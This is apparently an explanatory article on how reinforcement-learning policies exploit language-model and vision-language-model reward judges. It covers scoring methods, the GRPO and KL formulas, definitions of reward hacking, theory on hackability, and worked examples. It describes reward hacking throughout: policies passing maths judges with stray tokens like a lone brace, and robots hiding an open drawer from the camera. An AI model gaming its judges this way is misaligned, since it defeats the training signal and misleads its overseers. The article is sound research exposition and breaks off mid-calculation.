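# How reinforcement-learning policies exploit language-model and vision-language-model reward judges

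## Language and vision-language models as judges of an agent's behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn more of a numerical reward. For most of the field's history, programmers wrote the rule that computed the reward. More recently, researchers have also used large pretrained models as judges that supply it. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, compares a camera image with a sentence describing the task, or a chat model decides whether the agent's answer is right. A judge is frozen if its weights and prompt stay the same while the agent trains. Judges save a great deal of labour, but they make mistakes, and an agent that trains on a judge's score for long enough may end up collecting much of its reward from those mistakes.

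### What a reward is, and why it is hard to write

An agent's behaviour follows a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions given what the agent observes. One run from start to finish is a trajectory. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, define the return of a trajectory $\tau$ as the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

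$$g(\tau)=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, at most 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The same terms apply to a language model, where each action is the next token (a word or part of one), the trajectory is the whole answer, and there is usually a single reward, given at the end.

Someone has to supply the agent's reward. In games, a program can read it from the score or the winner, but other tasks are harder to program. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) point out that even in a simulator, where every variable is available, it is difficult to write code that decides whether an agent has built a house. On a real robot, the programmer has only sensor readings. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026)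 gives the example of detecting a successful placement by tracking coloured pixels in part of a camera image, a rule that a change of lighting could presumably break. The alternative is to have people label every attempt.

Text tasks are similarly divided. Exact checkers exist for the final answer to a maths problem and for code with unit tests, but Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) note in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* that none exists for proofs, partial credit or open-ended answers. Large developers already use judges for these tasks. Agnihotri and Kapoor report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4 model using the policy model itself as a rubric-guided judge, and that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, learned from a judge that writes a rubric and ranks candidate answers in a tournament.

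To find out whether a judge misleads a policy, an experimenter needs a true reward, meaning a measure of success that does not depend on the judge. Many controlled experiments therefore use simulated robots, where the simulator records the position of every object, or maths problems with known answers. The experimenter keeps the true reward out of training and uses it only to check the judge's scores.

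### Three ways to turn a pretrained model into a reward

The simplest judge is CLIP, a pair of networks that learned from images and their captions. One network turns an image into a vector, the other turns a sentence into a vector, and matching pairs end up pointing in similar directions. Rocamonde and colleagues take the cosine of the angle between the two vectors as the reward. With $u$ for the vector of the task sentence and $v_s$ for the vector of the image that the simulator renders in state $s$,

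$$r(s)=\cos(u,v_s)=\frac{u\cdot v_s}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v_s\rVert}$$

A sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" was enough to train a simulated robot to kneel. However, the similarity score between image and sentence has no natural zero, and much of it reflects things unrelated to the task, such as the presence of a robot in the picture. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore offer a variant that adds a neutral sentence ("a humanoid robot"). This variant reduces the influence of the parts of the image vector that do not lie along the direction from the neutral sentence to the goal sentence.

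Cosine similarity rises and falls but never announces that the task is done. Baumli and colleagues get a yes or no out of CLIP by making the goal sentence compete with other sentences. They apply a softmax, which turns a list of similarities into probabilities that sum to 1, and then a cut-off $\beta$:

$$p_{l}=\frac{\exp\big(f(o)\cdot g(l)/T\big)}{\sum_{l'}\exp\big(f(o)\cdot g(l')/T\big)},\qquad r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p_l>\beta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

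In this formula $f(o)$ is the image vector, $g(l)$ is the vector of the goal sentence, and $T$ is a temperature that controls how much small differences in similarity count. Suppose an image has similarity 0.27 to "a closed drawer", 0.25 to "an open drawer" and 0.20 to "a cup on a table". At a temperature of 0.01 the first sentence gets a probability of 0.88, so with a cut-off of 0.8, a lead of only 0.02 in similarity earns the full reward. The choice of alternative sentences also matters, because a half-closed drawer only has to look more like "a closed drawer" than like anything else on the list. Baumli and colleagues draw the alternatives from goals known to be achievable in the environment and keep them fixed during training.

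The most common judge in recent work is a chat model or vision-language model that is given a question. In the simplest version, the model answers yes or no and the reward is 1 or 0. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) compared this with progress scores from 1 to 5 on three simulated robot tasks. Policies trained on a learned progress score did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's own signal, while those trained on the learned yes/no reward did significantly worse. The judge can also be asked several times. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) sample their judge eight times per answer and use the share of favourable votes as the reward, so six out of eight gives 0.75.

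An experimenter can also use the model's probabilities directly instead of its written reply. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, show a model a video with the claim that the robot completes a named task, and use the log-probability of the word "True" as the reward. They argue that open models are poor at writing precise numbers even when they have understood the video. Across 33 robot datasets, the rank correlation between score and time in successful videos was 0.87 for this method and 0.22 for one that asks the same 8-billion-parameter model for numbers. A probability also lets the experimenter set a stricter threshold for success. *VLAW* (2026), a paper on training robot policies together with a simulated world, reports that a plain yes/no question produced too many false successes, and that requiring a probability above 0.8 for "yes" cut them substantially.

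Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, uses a version of this that recurs in the experiments on text. Before a language model picks its next token it gives every candidate a raw score, the logit. Wang takes the difference between two of them and rescales it:

$$G=\text{logit}(\text{Yes})-\text{logit}(\text{No}),\qquad r=\sigma(aG+b),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$G$ is the logarithm of the odds of "Yes" against "No". The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted on answers whose correctness is known, so that the scores are calibrated. Agnihotri and Kapoor give the example that about 80% of the answers that receive 0.8 should be correct. If only 60% of answers with $G=3$ are correct, the raw value $\sigma(3)\approx 0.95$ is too high, and constants such as $a=0.4$ and $b=-0.8$ lower it to $\sigma(0.4\times 3-0.8)\approx 0.60$.

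As long as $a$ is positive, calibration never changes which of two answers scores higher, so a wrong answer that outranked a right one still does. The constants also depend on the answers used to fit them. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted theirs on 1,024 answers from other models, and when they trained a policy only on problems it mostly failed, the judge's average score was 0.28 against a true accuracy of 0.17.

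### What the judge has to go on

A judge can score only the input it receives. The CLIP judge of Rocamonde and colleagues receives one rendered frame, which does not show how the scene came about. Video judges receive more, but usually only a sparse sample of the video. In *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the robot reward model Robometer receives eight frames of an attempt and returns a probability of success at the last frame. Gumbsch and colleagues call their judge once per episode, at the end, largely to save computation.

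Other judges read text. Baumli and colleagues mention earlier systems for a two-dimensional survival game that compared a text caption of each event with a text goal, without using images. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of judges for agents that operate computers, gives each judge the last five states of a run and the agent's own reasoning and action text, and the judge returns success or failure. When the agent's output is itself text, the judge reads the answer. Kenton and colleagues give the judge the question and the visible answer but withhold the private reasoning that came before it.

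*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) calls such a judge reference-free if it gets the question and the answer but no known correct answer. A judge with a reference checks whether the answer matches it, while a reference-free judge has to work out for itself whether the answer is correct. Agents also differ in how much they control the evidence. A robot can influence a camera image only by moving things, but a language model writes the whole answer its judge reads.

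### How training uses the score

Two training methods appear throughout this literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits how far each update can move the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely.

GRPO's treatment of rewards affects which of a judge's errors matter. In the notation of *MIRL* (2026), a paper on training vision-language models, each answer's reward $r_i$ becomes an advantage

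$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu_G}{\sigma_G}$$

where $\mu_G$ and $\sigma_G$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A positive advantage pushes an answer's probability up, a negative one pushes it down, and the size sets how hard. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, work with groups of eight and yes/no rewards. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the group, each accepted answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{7(1-q)/(8q)}$. A lone accepted answer gets about 2.5, whereas each of six accepted answers gets 0.54. When the judge accepts all eight or none, the rewards do not differ and the group contributes nothing.

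A wrongly accepted answer therefore gets the most weight on problems the policy usually fails. Early in the training runs of Lyu and colleagues, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones, which gave each accepted trick on a hard problem about 2.6 times the weight of one on an easy problem. Agnihotri and Kapoor use a variant of GRPO without the division by $\sigma_G$, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. In the example above, the lone accepted answer would get 0.875 and each of the six would get 0.25.

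Many set-ups also hold the policy near its starting point with a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a trained policy $\pi$ and a starting policy $\pi_0$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The KL divergence of the trained policy from the starting policy is zero when the two agree. When it is 1, an answer that the trained policy produces is typically $e\approx 2.7$ times as likely as it was at the start. *FairJudge* (2026), a paper on training judges, uses a form of GRPO that subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the objective. Lyu et al. and Wang leave the penalty out, so nothing in their objective pulls the policy back toward its starting point. In their work, KL divergence is still a useful measure of optimization pressure, meaning how far training has pushed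 the policy toward high scores.

### A drawer that only looks closed

In a hypothetical example, a robot has to close a drawer, and a vision-language model scores the final image from a camera in front of it. Out of 100 attempts by the untrained policy, 20 close the drawer. Another 70 leave it plainly open and score 0.1. The remaining 10 also leave it open, but the arm stops in front of the gap and hides it from the camera, and the model scores them 0.9. If any score above 0.5 counts as a success, these 10 failures are false positives. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that the judge scores as successes, here 10 out of 80, or 12.5%.

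FPR depends on the cut-off score, but a second measure, AUROC, does not. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Suppose half of the 20 real successes score 0.95 and the other half 0.8. All of them score above the 70 plain failures, and half score above the 10 blocked views, which gives an AUROC of 0.94. The AUROC against the blocked views alone is only 0.5, a weakness that the 70 easy failures hide in the overall figure.

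Luo and colleagues tested Robometer on a task in which a simulated robot had to open the middle one of several drawers. Robometer separated successes from all failures with an AUROC of 0.85, but it separated successes from attempts that opened the wrong drawer with an AUROC of only 0.54.

Both measures therefore depend on the set of failures as well as on the judge. For text, Lyu and colleagues compute a separate FPR for each trick by submitting a fixed string as the answer to each of 471 maths problems and counting how often the judge accepts it. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from 2026, was given the correct answer and still accepted a lone opening brace on 85% of the problems, but it accepted "Thought process:" on only 3%. The set of failures also changes as the policy trains. In one of Wang's pairings, the judge at first accepted 16% of the policy's wrong answers to school maths problems,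 and 47% after a hundred steps of training against it. The judge was frozen and the cut-off fixed, so the increase came from a change in the wrong answers.

### The argument at issue

Language-model and vision-language-model judges all make errors. Lee and colleagues tested 22 vision-language models on recordings of real robots and found none that did well across tasks. Training can turn rare errors into common ones, because a policy that happens to produce a wrongly accepted behaviour gets rewarded for it and produces it more often. Gumbsch and colleagues saw this on a simulated assembly task, where the judge's reward climbed throughout training but the robot never completed the task. Exploitation is, roughly, this kind of rise in highly scored failures. A stronger policy, with more skill, more training or more freedom of action, may also reach errors that a weaker one never would.

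Researchers disagree about whether a better judge makes up for this. Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023), discussing their CLIP reward experiments in *VLM-RM*, named robustness to optimization pressure as the first major open question. In the simulated tasks of Lee and colleagues, more accurate judges produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. But when Lyu and colleagues compared two related judges on hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one of three. Kenton and colleagues hold that the problem grows worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy, which would make the gap between the two decisive. Wang raises the possibility that the judge's own accuracy matters most, whatever the policy. If the gap is decisive, a judge that is safe today has to improve along with every new policy, whereas if accuracy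 matters most, a good enough judge might stay safe for some time.

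## What counts as exploiting a judge

The drawer judge in the example above accepts 10 of the untrained robot's 80 failures. That is a flaw in the judge, but the robot has not exploited anything yet. Exploitation occurs when training on a judge's score makes highly scored failures more frequent than the same training on the true reward would have made them. Let $\pi_J$ be the policy after training on the judge and $\pi_T$ the policy after training on the true reward, with the same starting policy, algorithm and number of attempts. The policy exploits the judge if

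$$E=P_{\pi_J}(\text{false positive})-P_{\pi_T}(\text{false positive})>0$$

where $P$ is a share of all attempts, successes included.

Suppose two copies of the drawer robot train for equally long, one on the judge and one on simulator state, and each then makes 100 attempts. The judge-trained copy closes the drawer 40 times, hides the gap from the camera 40 times and leaves the drawer plainly open 20 times. The simulator-trained copy closes it 70 times, hides the gap 10 times and leaves it plainly open 20 times. Then $E=0.40-0.10=0.30$. The simulator-trained copy hides the gap no more often than before, but its FPR has still risen from 12.5% to 33% (10 of 30 failures) because it has fewer other failures. A rising FPR is therefore weak evidence on its own. A comparison with the starting policy is also weak evidence, because a robot that gets better at reaching for drawers will probably produce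 more near misses whatever reward it trains on.

Most researchers call the problem reward hacking, but they define it differently. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also lists related terms such as reward gaming and specification gaming. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) counts any single situation and action where the score far exceeds the true reward, so the drawer judge would count as hacked before training began. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires that the score correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, and that the policy that optimizes the score end up with a lower true reward than the base policy had. The first condition excludes cases such as training on the exact opposite of the true reward, which also lowers the true reward but which nobody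 would call reward hacking.

By this standard, the drawer robot is not reward hacking, because its success rate doubled from 20% to 40%. The standard suits a designer choosing between the new policy and the old one, but it does not account for failures that become more common as the success rate rises.

### Four problems that look similar

Random scoring errors are easy to mistake for exploitation. Lee and colleagues show that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, gave 5 out of 5 to a failed attempt to pull out a drawer and 2 out of 5 to a successful one. If such errors are random, they don't change the direction of learning. For example, a judge that scores attempts 0 or 1 and gets a random 10% of them wrong gives an average reward of 0.1 to every type of failure and 0.9 to every success. This slows training but doesn't favor any type of failure. Experimenters can distinguish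 random errors from exploitable ones by sorting the failures that the judge accepted by type. Random errors occur in each type in proportion to how common it is, whereas exploitable errors are concentrated in a type of failure that the policy can repeat.

A score can also be too flat or too bumpy to learn from. Rocamonde and colleagues used CLIP to train a simulated car to drive up a mountain. With the plain default graphics, the score peaked in roughly the right place but gave poor guidance on the way there, so the policy never learned the task. With realistic textures and the neutral comparison sentence, it succeeded every time in most settings. Failure caused by poor guidance usually isn't exploitation, because the policy's judge score is usually low along with its success rate, and exploitation requires a high judge score.

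Sometimes the judge applies the task sentence correctly, but the sentence leaves out part of what the person wanted. A robot told to close a drawer might slam it and knock over a cup. Rocamonde and colleagues expect this risk to grow as tasks become more complex and harder to capture in one prompt, and to persist after CLIP's particular weaknesses are gone. One test is to show a careful person the sentence and the complete outcome. If that person would also accept the attempt, the sentence needs fixing.

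Finally, the policy may be unable to do the task. Rocamonde and colleagues never got their simulated humanoid to stand on one leg, and they suspect its round feet make this impossible. A run on the true reward would then fail as well. A policy that can't do the task can still exploit the judge, though. If both runs fail but the judge-trained policy's failures get high scores far more often, $E$ is still positive.

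### Three signatures, and the run that each one needs

The best-known sign is overoptimization, where the judge score keeps rising while the true reward peaks and then falls. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which the true reward collapsed suddenly. But training can also collapse for reasons unrelated to the judge, such as updates that are too large, so a collapse can be attributed to the judge only if the same run, trained on the true reward instead, does not collapse.

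Laidlaw and colleagues included this control in four simulated environments with hand-written scores. In a traffic simulator, the score was the average speed of the cars, and the true reward was the negative of total commuting time. The policy trained on speed learned to block the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could move freely. The true reward, in thousands, was −2.28 for the base policy, −57.38 for the policy trained on speed and −0.93 for the policy trained on commuting time. In their fifth environment, a language model trained on a small learned reward model, and a larger one served as the true reward. They left out the control there because, with enough training, the policy could hack the larger model too, which makes a larger judge a poor replacement for a true reward.

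In other cases the judge score rises while the true reward stays flat, as in the assembly task of Gumbsch and colleagues. The curve alone doesn't show why. The robot may have found failures that the judge overrates, or the judge may be giving deserved partial credit for getting closer, and in either case the task may be beyond the robot's ability. The experimenter needs a control run trained on the true reward, along with the judge's scores for that run's attempts. If the control learns the task, the judge held the policy back. If the control also fails to learn it, the experimenter can check whether the judge-trained policy's failures pass the cut-off more often than the control's. Successes may be too rare for the control to learn from them alone, so it may need a true reward that also rewards measured progress, like the one Luo and colleagues used in part of their study.

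A third pattern is easy to miss because true success and one kind of failure rise together. After training on Robometer, Luo and colleagues' robot opened the requested drawer 10.2 percentage points more often and a wrong drawer 10.9 points more often. Training on the simulator's signal instead raised the two rates by 13.9 and 1.6 points, and the second change is within the margin of error. Without that control, the robot would appear to be simply improving. Experimenters also have to record the type of failure, because the success rate alone doesn't show the increase in wrong-drawer openings. Luo and colleagues regard this pattern and overoptimization as two regimes of one process, in which success starts to fall when optimization is strong and the overrated failures receive the highest scores.

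### What theory says about scores that nearly match the truth

Skalse and colleagues wanted to know when a score could ever mislead. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that the pair ranks in opposite order:

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth one point. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's policy is a fixed list of rooms. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more together.

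The safe case disappears once the robot can act at random. If it cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, the score that counts the attic and the bedroom is 0.5, and so is the true reward. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time, the score falls to 0.4 while the true reward rises to 1.4. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result for any set of possible policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that the set includes a policy whose action probabilities can shift slightly in any direction without leaving the set. In that case, an unhackable pair of rewards must rank all policies in the set identically, unless one of the rewards treats them all as equal.

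The proof relies on the return being a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. If two rewards weight these counts differently in a way that matters for the ranking, some small change in the counts raises one return and lowers the other, and an open set has room for that change. Looking only at policies that are nearly optimal, or nearly deterministic, does not help, because those sets contain open sets too. A finite list of policies is different. As long as two of them behave differently, there is always some other non-trivial score that is unhackable.

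The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. It assumes nothing about how the environment works. A language model's answer fits if the whole answer counts as one action, but a judge that scores an entire video fits only if the state includes everything that has happened so far.

When answers are simply right or wrong, the condition is strict, because the judge must give every right answer to a question the same score and every wrong answer the same lower score. Take a judge that gives 0.9 to one right answer, 0.8 to another and 0 to everything wrong. A policy that gives the first answer 95% of the time and a wrong one otherwise averages 0.855, while a policy that always gives the second averages 0.8. The truth and the judge's score are therefore a hackable pair, yet a policy trained to the maximum score on this judge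 would always be right. Skalse and colleagues warn that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Their definition also counts good behaviour that the score rates low, which a policy is unlikely to reach while it is being trained to raise its score. The theorem shows that no judge with small errors is safe for every policy, but it gives no estimate of how often training will find those errors.

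Luo and colleagues cite a related result about judges that are nearly right. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, showed that a low prediction error on the training data does not guarantee low regret after optimization. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, give the measure of regret that Fluri and colleagues use:

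$$\text{normalized regret}=\frac{J_{\max}-J(\pi)}{J_{\max}-J_{\min}}$$

Regret is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. A policy can have high regret even when the judge's average error is low. For example, a hypothetical judge scores 1,000 sampled answers, giving 0.98 to 500 right answers, 0 to 499 wrong ones, and 1 to one other wrong answer. The judge's average error is about 0.011, yet the policy that maximizes its score gives that last wrong answer every time and has a regret of 1. This happens because the error is averaged over sampled answers, while the policy can move far away from that sample. Regret is also limited as a measure of damage. Marklund and colleagues object that comparing a policy with the best case cannot separate one that is merely short of perfect from one that does harm.

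Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for policies that do not move far. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between score $\tilde R$ and true reward $R$ under the base policy $\pi_0$, and let $\sigma$ stand for the standard deviation of each. Then

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

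$\chi^2$ measures how far the trained policy has moved from the base policy, and it penalizes behaviour that used to be rare much more heavily than KL divergence. The theorem requires a positive correlation, and the trained policy can only do things the base policy sometimes did. If $\rho=0.8$ and the score has risen by one standard deviation, then at $\chi^2=1$ the true reward must have risen by at least 0.5 standard deviations. At $\chi^2=4$ the bound drops to −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. In the example of the 1,000 answers, $\chi^2$ would be 999 and the bound would be too loose to be useful.

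### Why false positives cost more than false negatives

A judge can also err by rejecting a success, a false negative. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* that false positives do more damage. They trained agents to follow written instructions in three environments: Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game for which they wrote 97 instructions by hand; Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game; and a Minigrid task in which the agent must touch objects in the right order across several rooms. CLIP-type judges, which they had fine-tuned on each game, rewarded the agent for similarity between its behaviour and the current instruction.

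These judges' similarity scores stayed high when Huang and colleagues reversed videos, inserted "do not" into instructions and swapped the order of two steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents collected reward for falling off cliffs.

To isolate the effect of each error, Huang and colleagues replaced the judge with a program that read the agent's position in Montezuma's Revenge, where the goal was to leave through a particular door. Four of the six agents also received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Over five runs, agents with this novelty bonus alone always learned to reach the door. Adding accurate instruction rewards kept success at 100% and made learning faster. When the program also paid small rewards for coming near each target, success fell to 73.3%. When it ignored the order of the instructions, success fell to 16.7%, and the agent kept walking to the door without fetching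 the key. Since the accurate program serves as the true-reward control, this is a clear case of exploitation.

The evidence comparing false positives with false negatives is weaker. Huang and colleagues treat the agent with no instruction reward as the extreme case of a judge that misses every success. That agent did well only because the novelty bonus could solve the task alone; with neither reward, the agent never reached the door. In a second test, they either removed a given percentage of the correct rewards or added small rewards to the same percentage of irrelevant states, and the added rewards hurt more. But a game has far more irrelevant states than targets, so equal percentages produce many more false positives than false negatives.

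Their theoretical argument treats the judge's reward as an estimate of the best return still obtainable from a state. False negatives make the estimate too low, but as long as it is never too high, the loss from relying on it has a fixed upper bound. A single overrated state removes that bound, and the policy may then steer toward overrated states and meet more of them. Losing the bound does not prove that overrating does more harm than underrating. The argument also assumes that every successful route passes through the steps in the instructions, but in Montezuma's Revenge the novelty-seeking agent found a shortcut that skipped some of them.

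Huang and colleagues' remedy, BiMI (binary mutual information), accepts more false negatives in exchange for fewer false positives. The judge pays once per instruction, and only if its score passes a threshold $\hat q$, which they set so that about 90% of known successes pass. BiMI then subtracts a penalty for instructions that the judge accepts suspiciously often:

$$r=\max\big(\mathbf 1[\text{score}\ge\hat q]-p(l),\,0\big)$$

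The indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the score passes and 0 otherwise, and $p(l)$ is the share of all recent acceptances that went to instruction $l$. If "climb the ladder" accounts for 60% of acceptances, its reward falls to 0.4. The threshold controls how many successes the judge rejects but does not limit how many failures pass.

The table gives results for a judge that sees a single frame. Each number combines success rates over all the instructions, and higher is better.

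| Reward in training | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment only | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Environment and novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Environment and judge | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Environment and judge, binary reward only | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Environment and judge, full BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Environment, full BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

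The unmodified judge was worse than no judge in all three environments, though only slightly in Montezuma's Revenge. In Minigrid, the agent scored three times as high with BiMI as with the unmodified judge. Compared with the novelty bonus alone, which is a fairer baseline, BiMI gave a clear gain in Montezuma's Revenge, almost none in Minigrid and a loss in Crafter. Crafter requires the agent to repeat actions such as drinking water, and BiMI's penalty for frequent acceptances discourages this. Huang and colleagues also found that their fixed instructions hindered the agent in Crafter because they did not cover events such as a zombie attack. Part of the Crafter loss therefore comes from the instructions, and correcting the judge would not remove it.

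### An agent that only stands

Rocamonde and colleagues trained a humanoid to stand with its arms crossed, but it never succeeded. They conjecture that CLIP, the judge, cannot distinguish this pose from ordinary standing. Suppose they are right and the agent simply stands there. It is unclear whether this counts as exploitation, because the agent has found no trick and the judge does not score the failure above the success.

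Standing without crossing its arms counts as exploiting the judge if the humanoid is able to cross them. Plain standing is then a failure with a high score, and it is the usual outcome of training on the judge but would have been rare under training on the true reward. The definition does not require the failure to score higher than the success. The score does not change between the two poses, so the agent has no reason to move its arms once it stands. Standing scores much higher than lying on the floor, however, and that difference led the agent to the wrong pose.

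Other definitions disagree about this case. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the policy has not hacked the reward, because an untrained humanoid does not cross its arms either and the true reward cannot fall below zero. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the judge's reward and the true reward are a hackable pair, because the judge can give a higher score to a policy that does the task less often. If the judge gives 1 both for crossed arms and for standing normally, a policy that crosses its arms 90% of the time and falls over otherwise scores 0.9, while a policy that always stands normally scores 1 and never does the task.

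The agent did not exploit the judge if the simulated body cannot cross its arms, because an agent trained on the true reward would also fail and might stand just as often. Rocamonde and colleagues had no true reward for this task, so their experiment cannot show whether the agent exploited the judge. Training another agent on a reward computed from the positions of the arms, with the same algorithm and training time, would settle the question.

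## Why optimization makes a judge's errors more frequent

In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment, training on Robometer made the robot open the wrong drawer more often, although Robometer had scored such attempts slightly below real successes. The researchers call these attempts wrong-object failures because the robot performs the requested action on an object that the instruction does not name. A short calculation shows how training on a judge that scores successes higher can still make these failures more frequent.

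### The exponential tilt

Under a KL penalty, the policy maximizes its average score minus a price for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. With $r(\tau)$ for the judge score of a trajectory $\tau$, the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\,r(\tau)-\beta\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\ln\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence, and $\beta$ is its penalty coefficient. When $\beta$ is small, a small gain in score can outweigh the penalty for a large change in behaviour, so $1/\beta$ measures the strength of optimization. At $1/\beta=0$, the policy does not change.

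Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the policy that maximizes this objective. The derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gets there with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which enforces the condition that all probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(\tau)$ to zero gives

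$$r(\tau)-\beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Since $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are the same for every trajectory, $r(\tau)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$ must also be the same for every trajectory. This is the score that a trajectory earns minus the price of having made it more common. If it were higher for one trajectory than for another, the policy could gain by moving a little probability from the second to the first. Solving for $\pi$ gives

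$$\pi_\beta(\tau)=\frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_\tau \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Each trajectory's new probability is proportional to its old one times $e^{r/\beta}$, and $Z$ makes the new probabilities sum to 1. This reweighting is called an exponential tilt.

A zero derivative does not by itself prove that this is the maximum. The proof in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) rewrites the objective, in the notation used above, as

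$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_\beta)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi_\beta$, so the tilt is the only maximizer.

The true reward appears nowhere in the formula. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training diffusion models, compares two outcomes directly:

$$\frac{\pi_\beta(\tau_1)}{\pi_\beta(\tau_2)}=\frac{\pi_0(\tau_1)}{\pi_0(\tau_2)}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(\tau_1)-r(\tau_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

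For a given optimization strength, the final odds between two attempts depend only on their starting odds and the difference in their scores. At $1/\beta=2$, the odds of an attempt that scores 0.64 grow by a factor of 2.5 against one that scores 0.18, but by a factor of only 1.06 against one that scores 0.61. The judge's slight preference for successes over wrong-object failures therefore has almost no effect at this strength, while both become much more likely relative to attempts that score far lower.

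### Weak optimization: beating the average

Attempts come in types, such as successes, wrong-object failures and other failures. Let $p_0(c)$ be the share of type $c$ among the starting policy's attempts. Adding up the tilt over all attempts of that type gives its new share:

$$p_\beta(c)=p_0(c)\,\frac{M_c}{M}$$

Here $M_c$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting policy's attempts of type $c$, and $M$ is the average over all its attempts. A type grows if $M_c>M$. When $1/\beta$ is small, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1+r/\beta$, and the ratio becomes

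$$\frac{p_\beta(c)}{p_0(c)}\approx 1+\frac{\bar r_c-\bar r}{\beta}$$

where $\bar r_c$ is the type's average score and $\bar r$ is the average over all attempts. Under weak optimization, a type becomes more frequent exactly when its average score is above the overall average. It does not have to outscore the successes.

Luo and colleagues scored 512 attempts by each of two starting policies before training them. The first policy had learned only from demonstrations. Of its attempts, 17.2% succeeded, with an average Robometer score of 0.64, and 14.1% were wrong-object failures, with an average of 0.61. The remaining 68.7% averaged about 0.18, which puts the overall average at 0.32. Suppose for simplicity that every attempt of a type gets that type's average score. At $1/\beta=2$ the weights are $e^{1.28}\approx 3.60$, $e^{1.22}\approx 3.39$ and $e^{0.36}\approx 1.43$. Multiplying them by the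 starting shares gives 0.619, 0.478 and 0.985. Dividing each by their total, 2.081, gives about 30% successes, 23% wrong-object failures and 47% other failures.

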